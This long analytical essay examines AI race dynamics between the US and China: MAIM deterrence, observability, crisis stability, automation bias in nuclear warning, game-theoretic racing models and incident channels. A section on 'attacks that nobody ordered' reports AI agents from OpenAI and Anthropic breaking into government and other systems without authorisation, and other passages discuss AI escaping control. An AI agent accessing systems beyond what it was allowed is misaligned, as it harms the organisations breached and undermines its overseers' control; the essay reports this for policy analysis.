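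Their reply is convincing about the lower rungs of the escalation ladder but much less so about the upper ones. A government can credibly threaten covert sabotage, which is cheap and deniable, but sabotage will often only delay a rival's programme. Bombing data centres might achieve more, but between nuclear powers it could start a war that destroys both. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also expect deterrence to slow AI but not halt it permanently. They warn that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

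### Whether rivals can see each other's progress

A government can sabotage a dangerous project in time only if it can recognise one. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder than the MAIM proposal allows. Satellites and trade records can help count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had developed with far less money and infrastructure than American frontier models required. Senior American officials said it surprised them.

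A state could mistake a rival's harmless AI project for a threat, or overlook a real one. Arnold imagines American analysts watching China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States might then sabotage the project and provoke retaliation. Or it might miss a new design and do nothing while China reached superintelligence. Arnold expects the fear of overlooking a threat to outweigh the fear of a false alarm, because overlooking one could be an irreversible mistake. Each side would also know that the other has this fear, and might attack first to avoid being attacked.

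Arnold identifies other difficulties that make waiting less attractive. A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can report and interpret it. Work is spread across many companies and sites, at least a dozen of them in the United States alone, and China's closed political system makes its laboratories harder to infiltrate. Governments could also spread false information to hide their progress. Spying can raise tensions too, because an agent who monitors a rival's research can also steal it.

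Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of war, but they say it would do so in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They propose more transparency, including ways to verify where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They are right that the uncertainty would exist without MAIM. But MAIM makes sabotage a normal and expected response to it, which raises the number of occasions on which a false alarm could lead to an attack. Inspections would help, though rivals would have to agree to them before the most dangerous period, and Arnold notes that some of the necessary tools do not yet exist.

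Two governments with the same information about a rival's programme might still assign very different values to q. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expects China to be able to track technical developments inside American projects. But its *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also notes that more influential figures in China than in America seem sceptical that scaling up current language models will lead to superintelligence. AI capabilities are also harder to count than planes or missiles, and current methods for assessing them are imprecise, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

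### Where the line would be

Critics also ask what would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja name intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems develops the next generation without human researchers. They agree that a line drawn at "AGI" would be too vague but deny that a line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Many laws likewise rely on undefined words such as "reasonable". Continuing talks could clarify the line, and if talks failed, mild sabotage could signal that a rival had crossed it.

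The power grid is a poor comparison because everyone would notice a national blackout, while recursion would happen inside a company's computers. Recursion would probably also arrive gradually, and Rendall and colleagues observe that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI. Sabotage meant as a warning is also risky, because the victim may mistake it for the start of a campaign. Mueller notes that a rival can safely approach a precise line but might stay much further away from a vague one.

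*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would explicitly allow "Protective Actions" against a state developing superintelligence, with limited force as a last resort after diplomacy. The draft also sets out when such actions are acceptable, to make abuse harder. A treaty could supply the agreed threshold for action that MAIM lacks, but only for governments that joined.

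### What happens if one side wins quickly

MAIM also gives a racing state a reason to hurry. If it reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked, Mazarr argues, it could prevent the attack and escape the threat. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks that recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the process at months to years. If it were faster, they say, the monitoring that MAIM requires would let states commit to earlier red lines with wider safety margins.

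Drawing the line earlier makes an attack less worthwhile, because the rival's chance of dominance is lower at that stage. In the earlier example, a government with q at 0.3 does better to hold back, and its rival can work that out, so a threat to bomb data centres would not be believable. A threat of mild sabotage could be. If the attacker stood to lose 5 from sabotage instead of 20, sabotage would pass the test at q = 0.3 provided that it removed more than a sixth of the danger. Early lines therefore suit the mild actions at the bottom of the ladder, but MAIM needs early lines most when a breakthrough is fast, which is also when mild sabotage is least likely to be enough.

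### Beliefs, and three ways to avert an attack

Every quantity in the rule is a leader's estimate, so Mueller's warning about imagined disarming strikes applies to the whole race. He argues that deterrence depends less on the actual speed and consequences of progress towards AGI than on what decision-makers expect them to be. A mistaken belief could also lead a state to do nothing while its rival succeeded. Mueller notes that, rather than attack, China might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use.

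In a RAND exercise, participants advised on a scenario in which China, not an American company, was the first to cross a threshold to AGI. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, how seriously they considered responses that could undermine stability depended on whether they thought being first would bring a lasting advantage. The exercise is evidence of how advisers argue in a simulation, and weaker evidence of what leaders would do when an order could start a war.

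Mueller concludes that a leading state should not exaggerate the military potential of AGI. He admits that Washington has limited control over this, because bold claims help companies attract investment. He groups the ways to avert an attack into three approaches, each of which changes a different part of the attacker's calculation. Under the rule, halving s, doubling C or halving V would each raise the break-even value of q from 0.4 to 0.8.

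"Protect and preempt" mainly affects s. A state can hide, harden and defend its AI facilities, and avoid depending on any single one. These measures work whether or not a rival believes the state's threats, but the state has to pay for them in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. The state can also destroy the rival's means of attack before the rival uses them, but this could start the war the strategy is supposed to avoid.

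A strategy of "threaten and respond" deters attacks by increasing the harm an attacker expects to suffer in return. It appeals to countries that already have powerful armed forces, and the American and Chinese arsenals probably do discourage large attacks on each other's AI industries. Small attacks are harder to deter, because a threat of massive retaliation is not credible and a covert attacker may hope that nobody will identify it. Threatening to inflict equal damage may not be enough either. Mueller observes that a state losing the race might gladly give up its own AI sector to destroy the leader's, like a chess player trading a rook for a queen.

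"Reassure and reward" aims to make a rival's future more tolerable if it does not attack. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that desperation drove to a disastrous war, and can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they faced decisive defeat in AI. The United States could offer joint development, greater transparency or, more radically, deliberate vulnerability to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that Washington show it would not use a decisive advantage to trample others. This might work even if some suspicion remains, since a rival only has to become confident enough not to attack.

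Reassuring a rival is difficult, by Fearon's argument, because the rival cannot enforce a promise about what a much stronger United States will do. Mueller advises offering benefits that continue only while both sides behave well, and designing agreements so that neither side gains much by breaking them.

These approaches can conflict, because a state cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival. In the MAIM proposal, Hendrycks and colleagues want rival projects to remain vulnerable enough to sabotage, while Mueller recommends removing weaknesses that might invite an attack. He doubts that deliberate vulnerability would be easy to arrange for the American AI industry, which is large, privately owned and has many redundant parts. Both sides have reason to support better tools for identifying the source of a covert attack, since these would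 help deterrence without threatening anyone.

### RAND's two alternatives

In 2026 RAND researchers proposed two strategies that do not rely on threats to sabotage AI projects. Under one of them, Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would show restraint in using new capabilities. Each would invest in intelligence on the other's progress and on dangerous incidents, and would keep investing in AI so that it did not fall decisively behind. The central element is resilience, which for Mazarr means dispersed and protected AI facilities, stronger infrastructure, better cybersecurity and a population prepared for disruption.

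The strategy depends on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across different fields, and by several technical routes. States would still have to test discoveries and build factories, so no single moment would give one of them complete dominance. He thinks leaders will see this and be less tempted to attack. The more pressing dangers would then be smaller ones that accumulate, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, or AI systems escaping control.

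Fearon's model supports this reasoning if the forecast is correct. In the model, a rise in power that caused an attack when it came all at once caused none when it came in eight steps. Mazarr accepts that a single dramatic threshold could change everything, but says the strategy's assurances and resilience would soften the shock. They would help, but promises not to attack would be under the greatest strain when a government thought it was about to lose. The forecast is also disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja expect recursion to turn a short lead into an overwhelming one.

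In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could withstand whatever course AGI took. They try to avoid relying on any particular speed of AI progress, and their strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. They draw on developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War, and they want to keep decision-makers' long-term options open.

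Rideout is the more cautious choice because its usefulness does not depend on progress being gradual. It still requires effective counters and enough time to put the defences in place. It would fail if a rival's capabilities improved faster than the United States could adapt, which is also a problem for Mazarr's strategy. China could also see heavily protected American data centres, along with counters to its own new weapons, as preparation to finish the race without interference. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy would be less alarming if Washington paired it with some of the transparency that Mazarr recommends.

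## How fear and haste could start a war in a crisis

A government can debate for months whether to launch a preventive attack on a rival's AI project. In a crisis it may have only minutes, and if it thinks the rival is about to attack, it may strike first even if the rival does not want a war. Schelling's 1958 paper on surprise attack begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may fear that the other will shoot, and knowing that the other has the same fear gives each a further reason to shoot.

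### When fear is enough

The hypothetical government's 60 per cent threshold for striking first follows from a general rule. Let *a* be the government's loss if it strikes first, *b* its loss if it is struck, and *p* its estimate of the chance that its rival will attack. Striking brings a loss of *a* whether or not the rival would have attacked, and waiting brings an average loss of *p* × *b*, so the government does better to strike when *p* is greater than *a*/*b*.

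When *b* is 100, the threshold is 60 per cent if *a* is 60, and 95 per cent if well-hidden enemy missiles raise *a* to 95. If *a* is only 20, because a first strike would destroy nearly everything the rival has, a 21 per cent chance of attack exceeds the threshold. Kent and Thaler's index does not include *p*, the chance of attack, which can change overnight.

Schelling saw that each side's *p* depends on the other's. Suppose each of two governments sees a 15 per cent chance that the other has already decided to attack. Each knows its own threshold but not its rival's, which it thinks is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10 and 50 per cent. A rival with the same 15 per cent fear has a one in eight chance of having a threshold below 15, in which case it will attack out of fear. Adding this possibility raises the chance of attack to about 26 per cent. But the rival can do the same sum,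 and its greater fear makes it more likely to attack. Repeating the calculation gives 48 per cent, then 96, then certainty.

If the thresholds lie between 60 and 100 per cent instead, a 15 per cent fear of attack leads no government to strike, and the estimate stays at 15. That is the best argument for forces that can survive an attack. Some danger remains even with such forces, because two governments that were both certain of an attack would both strike, and so prove each other right. The spiral also could not start if neither government saw any chance that the other wanted war.

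AI could lower *a* by helping an attacker disarm its rival. During a confrontation, though, AI would probably have more effect on *p* and on how much time a government has to estimate *p*.

### Minutes to judge a warning

Nuclear command systems have traditionally given leaders about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). The article argues that hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to steer around sensors and defences, could cut this to less than ten minutes. AI would be only partly responsible, because these weapons also evade radar by flying lower than ballistic missiles. Satellites can still detect their launch. But the article is right that haste harms judgement, because leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, American officials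 proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days, then had time to drop them.

Horowitz describes a less direct route to war, in which AI speeds up conventional fighting and a government fears it could lose before it can decide anything. It might then adopt launch on warning, firing before the enemy's missiles land, or authorise commanders in advance to fire. He also sees reasons for doubt, since war plans already allow for rapid conventional defeat, and software that recognises a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think.

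The best-known false alarm came in 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system Oko showed incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. How much a government should trust such an alarm depends heavily on how likely it thought an attack was beforehand. The table is for a system that never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. It compares the three thresholds above with the probability that an alarm is real on a quiet day and on two increasingly tense ones. For simplicity, a strike ordered on the alarm still counts as striking first.

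| Chance of attack that day, before the alarm | Chance after the alarm | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 20% and 60% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 20%, 60% and 95% |

More accurate warning helps less than one might expect, because it can also make a government readier to act on an alarm. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, an alarm on the day in the middle row would mean a 99 per cent chance of attack instead of 91. A government with a threshold of 95 per cent would previously have ignored such an alarm but would now act on it. Governments with thresholds below 91 per cent would clearly benefit, because they would have acted on either alarm and would now face fewer false ones. Greater accuracy is therefore safest when governments also use it as a reason to wait for a second sensor. That sensor has to be independent, which it would not be if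 one AI model interpreted the data from both.

Horowitz points out that there is no large record of nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train a machine-learning warning system on simulated ones. Enemies or third parties could also try to hack or deceive it. An untested system is most likely to go wrong in a crisis, when it would see unfamiliar things such as forces moving in ways they never do in peacetime.

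False information can reach leaders by other routes. AI Frontiers notes that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online and spread them. A fake video is easier to check than a radar track, but someone still has to take the time to check it.

### Trusting the machine too much

Horowitz fears that Petrov's successors might not doubt their machines as he did, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much and let them make judgements that people make better. In experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people who had none. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, completely reliable indicators. In 2003, misplaced confidence in the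 system that identified targets for American Patriot missiles led to deadly friendly fire.

Horowitz expects the danger to change as people gain experience with a technology. At first they expect too much of it, then after some accidents they trust it too little, and eventually they judge it accurately. Crises are most dangerous in the first period, when a military might put an unreliable system in charge of warning, or take risks because it overrates its own surveillance. Too little trust can also be dangerous, since officers might ignore a system that correctly identified a false alarm, though Horowitz thinks a little excess doubt about missile warnings might be useful.

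He and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge and experience of AI were especially prone to overconfidence in it. That supports his case for training operators. The finding is less reassuring about presidents and ministers, who may first see a warning system's output during a crisis.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

Cyberattacks are often hard to trace, and AI adds the possibility that no human ordered them. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's models had broken into government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) dates the incident to 18 June and reports that the agent had been researching public spending on medicines. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that the unauthorised access happened during internal training and evaluation.

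The models reached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, but no individual medical records. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that the breaches also affected a crime statistics bureau and a state health department. They add that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and that Anthropic disclosed the same month that its agents had compromised at least three organisations. In early October, OpenAI disclosed another Australian break-in (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026).

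The Australian case shows that an AI agent can break into a foreign government's systems without anyone telling it to, but Australia did not mistake the accident for an attack. Its officials apparently learned of the Medicare break-in only when OpenAI told them, and as an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect a hostile act by Washington.

The delay is the most worrying part of the story for crisis stability. OpenAI first learned of the suspected breaches in mid-August, about eight weeks after the June incident, and notified Medicare on 10 September, by email to a general government inbox. By comparison, the Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days. If a similar agent had entered a Chinese military network during a confrontation over Taiwan, and the Chinese had noticed, the American government could not have explained the intrusion, because the company itself did not know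 about it, and even an honest denial would have been false.

Accidents of this kind can also make governments calmer, because once officials know that agents sometimes break into systems by mistake, an intrusion is weaker evidence of a coming attack. But a state that was preparing an attack could then blame its intrusions on a stray agent. AI Frontiers argues that because states keep their military AI secret, opposing systems will probably meet for the first time in a real confrontation, and neither side will know how they will interact.

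### Would a secure state take fewer risks?

Horowitz claims that a state sure of its second-strike capability will take fewer risks with automation. But a state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war has reason to accept software that makes its response faster but less reliable. He therefore expects vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than the United States.

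Some evidence fits this argument. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for giving AI a central role in the nuclear system, and in 2016 the general in charge of the air force's nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew on board the new B-21. Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, which Horowitz connects with its weakness in conventional forces. But this pattern could have other causes. For example, pilots run air forces and may prefer crewed aircraft.

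The Soviet system Perimeter is a harder case. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Most say that if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads at the time, but it seems to have feared that no one would be alive to give the order. A state therefore needs confidence in its command system as well as in its missiles. AI could undermine the restraint that Horowitz expects, because the most worrying way it could help disarm a rival is through cyberattacks on command systems. A state that lost confidence in its command system might automate its response, which would give its rivals another reason to fear it.

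Horowitz also thinks autocrats may be more willing to take risks with AI, because they distrust their own officers and machines do not disobey. AI Frontiers argues the opposite, that such leaders are the least likely to hand a decision to anyone else. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party leader, can order a nuclear launch. Both views could be right, since a leader might keep the decision and automate everything below it, removing officers who, like Petrov, might recognize a false alarm.

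Horowitz makes a plausible prediction that nobody has tested yet. Armed forces have barely begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems, so he says researchers cannot yet make even a weak empirical claim about its effect on stability. His three periods of trust are a conceptual model that he does not fit to data, and he leaves the link between secure forces and caution as a question for the future. His argument covers software built for specific tasks, not AGI.

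### Simulated crises

Researchers have tried to fill this gap with simulations. A King's College London study that made headlines in February 2026 found that language models in simulated international crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. AI Frontiers argues that this figure has little to do with how a nuclear war would start, because no government would let a model make that choice.

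There are several reasons to doubt that states would let AI make nuclear decisions. Nobody has data on fighting a nuclear war to train a model on, and enemies could manipulate a model's inputs. American law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Politicians rarely doubt their own judgement, and one who proposed giving this decision to AI would face public fury. A review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none that concerned nuclear decisions.

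This argument is convincing against the idea that a model might hold launch authority, but weaker against the possibility that models give advice. AI Frontiers maintains that leaders would not follow a machine against their own judgement, but in the experiments on automation bias people followed an aid despite good evidence against it in front of them. A leader with ten minutes to decide may not have formed a judgement. Models could also shape the decision earlier, when staff use them to summarise intelligence or draw up options. A summary that left out the case for waiting would matter even if a human chose from the list. The 95 per cent figure is therefore a useful warning about models as advisers. It does not estimate the chance of nuclear war, since a simulated leader has no country to lose and the result depends on the scenarios the researchers wrote.

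Exercises with human players, such as one RAND ran on China reaching AGI first, add the judgement that such simulations lack, but they also depend on an invented scenario.

### Human control and incident channels

The simplest measure is a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. The United States declared in 2022 that it would do so, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state confident in its second-strike capability gives up almost nothing by making this promise. Horowitz admits that states unsure of theirs, which have the strongest reasons to automate, may be the least willing to make it. The promise also doesn't prevent automation bias, because a state could keep it even if the person in control approved whatever the computer recommended.

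Other measures aim to stop an accident from escalating. Horowitz proposes an agreement under which states would tell each other about the autonomous systems they deploy and about accidents involving them. His model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which used notification and shared information and, he thinks, mildly reduced the risk that encounters between American and Soviet ships would lead to war. He expects an agreement on autonomous systems to work best in peacetime. Nobody can see from outside how autonomous a machine is, and it is hard to prove that a software failure was an accident. Governments may also hesitate to share details that reveal their capabilities or help a rival make its own systems more reliable.

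The difficulty of proving an accident matters because an attacker would also claim one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an intrusion is the start of an attack. A message calling it a mistake should not change that estimate if guilty and innocent rivals would both send one. If an innocent rival would always hand over the agent's logs and a guilty one could produce convincing logs only one time in ten, receiving them should cut the estimate to about 4 per cent. Governments therefore need evidence to send over a hotline, and in the American case private companies would hold most of it.

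Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026 produced the first steps towards such a channel for AI. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts. The US government announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, with an exchange due by November, and a bilateral channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government said that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, and that AI must remain under human control. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

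The summit did not limit what either country may build, and Lonergan notes that its measures have no enforcement or verification. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate, rather than as arms control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs.

The follow-up meeting took place in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the meeting, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the new dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. But officials did not say publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI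 Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This goes beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The word "major" could also exclude the smaller operations that are most likely to be misread, such as cyber intrusions.

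A rule about military decisions would not cover an agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal, so such a case would have to be handled through the incident channel. In a crisis, that would work only if companies detected these break-ins and reported them to their own governments within hours.

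## Why states race, and when they could stop

An incident channel may keep a confrontation from getting worse, but it does nothing about the competition that makes the rivals suspicious. Most of that competition happens between crises, when each government decides how fast to develop AI without knowing what the other will do. Both may speed up even though they would prefer a slower pace.

### The security dilemma

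*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, gives the classic account of this problem. A state that strengthens its defences often makes its neighbours feel less secure. They strengthen theirs, and everyone ends up spending more without being safer. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when nobody could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

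Offensive and defensive AI capabilities are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own networks or break into a rival's. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing in the same volume as Fearon and Mueller, adds that rivals can see little of each other's progress. Arnold raised the same objection to MAIM.

Even sensible precautions can look threatening to a rival. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, advises the United States to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. American officials may see these steps as insurance, but a Chinese official who read the advice would have good reason to guard Chinese projects more closely and speed them up.

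### What a country gains by speeding up

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model the race as a game between two identical countries. Each chooses, once and at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risks. Exactly one country will develop AGI first. It receives a value A, and the other receives B, because a country that comes second can still adopt the technology.

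If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the harm from disasters such as misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

Suppose the rival is cautious. A country that is also cautious can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other shows that accelerating pays if

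(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the first-mover advantage. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, accelerating raises the chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent, and coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, so the left side is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

| What the two countries do | Payoff to one country if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
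| Both are cautious | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates and its rival is cautious | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| It is cautious and its rival accelerates | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 4 |

With c at 1, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 5 each, when they could have had 6 each by both being cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With c at 2, a country whose rival is cautious has no reason to accelerate, so mutual caution is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, which makes this a coordination game, where the countries' problem is to settle on the better outcome.

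If the winner could credibly promise the loser a larger share of the benefits, so that B rose from 2 to 6, the left side of the inequality would fall to 0.8 and caution would be stable even with c at 1. But Fearon's objection to unenforceable promises applies, since the winner would be in a strong position to break this one.

The first-mover advantage may also be smaller than racing states assume. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no clear finish line and that competitors will copy whatever the leader builds. It notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models has shrunk from more than a year to a few months. Anyone who expects automated research to turn a gap of months into an overwhelming lead will estimate a much higher A − B.

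### Why danger alone does not stop a race

The lower half of the table shows the choice facing a country whose rival has already accelerated. When c is 1, the country gets 5 if it races and 3.4 if it holds back. When c is 2, it gets 4 if it races and 2.4 if it doesn't. Racing is better by 1.6 in both cases because c is subtracted from the country's payoff whether it races or not. Even if c were 100, the country would still race, since it could expect −94 from racing and −95.6 from holding back.

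*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same result with a different model and compares it with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a state that waits survives, so a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here I is the loss from striking itself, π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, and D is the damage if it does not. With I at 10 and π at 0.9, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about 22 when D is 100, or about 122 when D is 1,000. More destructive weapons therefore make both sides more cautious. In the AGI race, waiting does not make a disaster less likely, because the rival carries on regardless, so the threshold for going ahead doesn't depend on D.

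Both results rest on the strong assumption that one country's restraint would not reduce the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerated projects might be more dangerous than one. Suppose the shared cost is 2 if one country accelerates and 4 if both do. A country whose rival is accelerating would then get 2.4 by holding back and 2 by accelerating, so it would hold back.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) build a model in which restraint reduces the danger, because the risk depends on how careful the winner was. A state that wins after racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of experts. A state that "pauses" wins less often, but never causes a catastrophe if it does win. They measure the harm from a catastrophe in multiples of the value of a safe victory.

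In one model, two evenly matched rivals race, the winner takes everything, and extra speed strongly affects who wins. A mutual pause is then stable if a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Above about 8.9 times, pausing is rational even while the rival races. If the outcome depends more on luck, cutting corners helps less, and the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. A government that took human extinction seriously as a possible result would put the harm above all these thresholds, while one that imagined a bad industrial accident might put it below them.

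A lead makes the state ahead more willing to pause and the state behind less willing. In the case where speed matters most, a leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning at equal speed would pause, even against a racing rival, once a catastrophe was about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good. The state behind would pause only once it was about 3.6 times as bad. Between those thresholds, the leader slows down and its rival speeds up to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". They say that an all-out race is most likely when states are nearly level, but their formulas also make a mutual pause easiest to sustain then, because neither side is desperate to catch up.

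This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States would stay well ahead so that it could "cash in" part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan assumes both that China would not attack before the United States finished and that the United States would want to use its lead for safety.

However, the model covers less than the paper's title suggests. Two states that "pause" in the model keep developing AI, and one of them still wins. It therefore describes very careful development, whereas a true moratorium would have to be stable even though nobody won.

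In the RAND model, the danger matters again as soon as a government is unsure what its rival is doing. If it thinks there is a probability r that the rival is being cautious, its expected gain from accelerating in the example is 1.6 − rc, so it does better to hold back if r is greater than 1.6/c. When the danger, c, is 2, the government must be more than 80 per cent confident that its rival is being cautious, but when c is 16, anything above 10 per cent is enough. Greater danger therefore lowers the trust that two uncertain rivals need in order to hold back, though it will not stop a race against a rival that is certainly racing.

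### When the prize is near or far

AGI will not arrive on a date known in advance, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose a pace and keep it over many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive. The countries then collect an interim payoff from ordinary progress, such as better products. Each gets C if both are cautious, while a country that accelerates alone gets F. Mutual caution is stable if

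((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

With c = 1 again, the long bracket equals 0.6. If p is 0.9, AGI takes ten rounds to arrive on average and the left side is about 0.07, so caution is stable if its payoff in each round is just slightly higher than the payoff from accelerating. If p is 0.5, AGI takes two rounds on average and the left side is 0.6, so the payoff from caution has to be much higher. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier while AGI is likely to be some way off.

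That holds only while racing is tempting. With c at 2, the bracket is −0.4, and mutual caution can survive even if accelerating has a higher payoff in the meantime, by up to 0.04 a round when p is 0.9 and up to 0.4 when p is 0.5. Such a short-term gain may be the more realistic case, since customers tend to reward whoever releases the best model. Governments that feared a reckless AGI more than they wanted to win would find restraint easier to sustain as AGI came closer.

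Countries can also react to each other. Suppose both agree to be cautious, and to accelerate permanently if either cheats. If the interim payoffs are all equal, the agreement holds as long as c is greater than 1.6 × (1 − p). When c is 1, the value that made the one-time choice a prisoner's dilemma, p must be above 0.375.

In this version, a round is the time it takes to notice cheating. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any three months and inspectors catch cheats within three months, p is 0.9 and the agreement is safe. If a cheat can go unnoticed for three years, p is only about 0.28 and the agreement fails. Abraham and colleagues argue more generally that a threat to punish cheating is useful only to a country that can detect it.

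The model has many acknowledged limitations. Coming second might be better than coming first, and haste might cause accidents that slow a country down. The countries might face different payoffs, have private information, interpret the same facts differently or move at different times. The chance of AGI might grow as research accumulates, and in reality there are more than two competitors.

Fixing p also means that accelerating in this model changes who gets AGI first but never makes it arrive sooner. Caution in the model therefore gains no extra time for safety research, which is a large part of what advocates of a slower pace want.

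### Whether winning would be worth it

Katzke and Futerman question whether A is so large. For the sake of argument, they accept the two assumptions that make racing look necessary, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that on those assumptions a state has to get past three dangers to benefit from winning: a rival might go to war to stop the project, the winner might lose control of its system, and a controlled system might destroy the winner's political order.

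A system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would threaten its owner too if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman also argue that superintelligence would be decisive only if its abilities grew too quickly for rivals to keep up, and that control would be hardest during such rapid growth. Whichever company, official or agency controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign enemies, which would make a coup much easier. An American project meant to protect democracy from China could end up destroying it in the United States.

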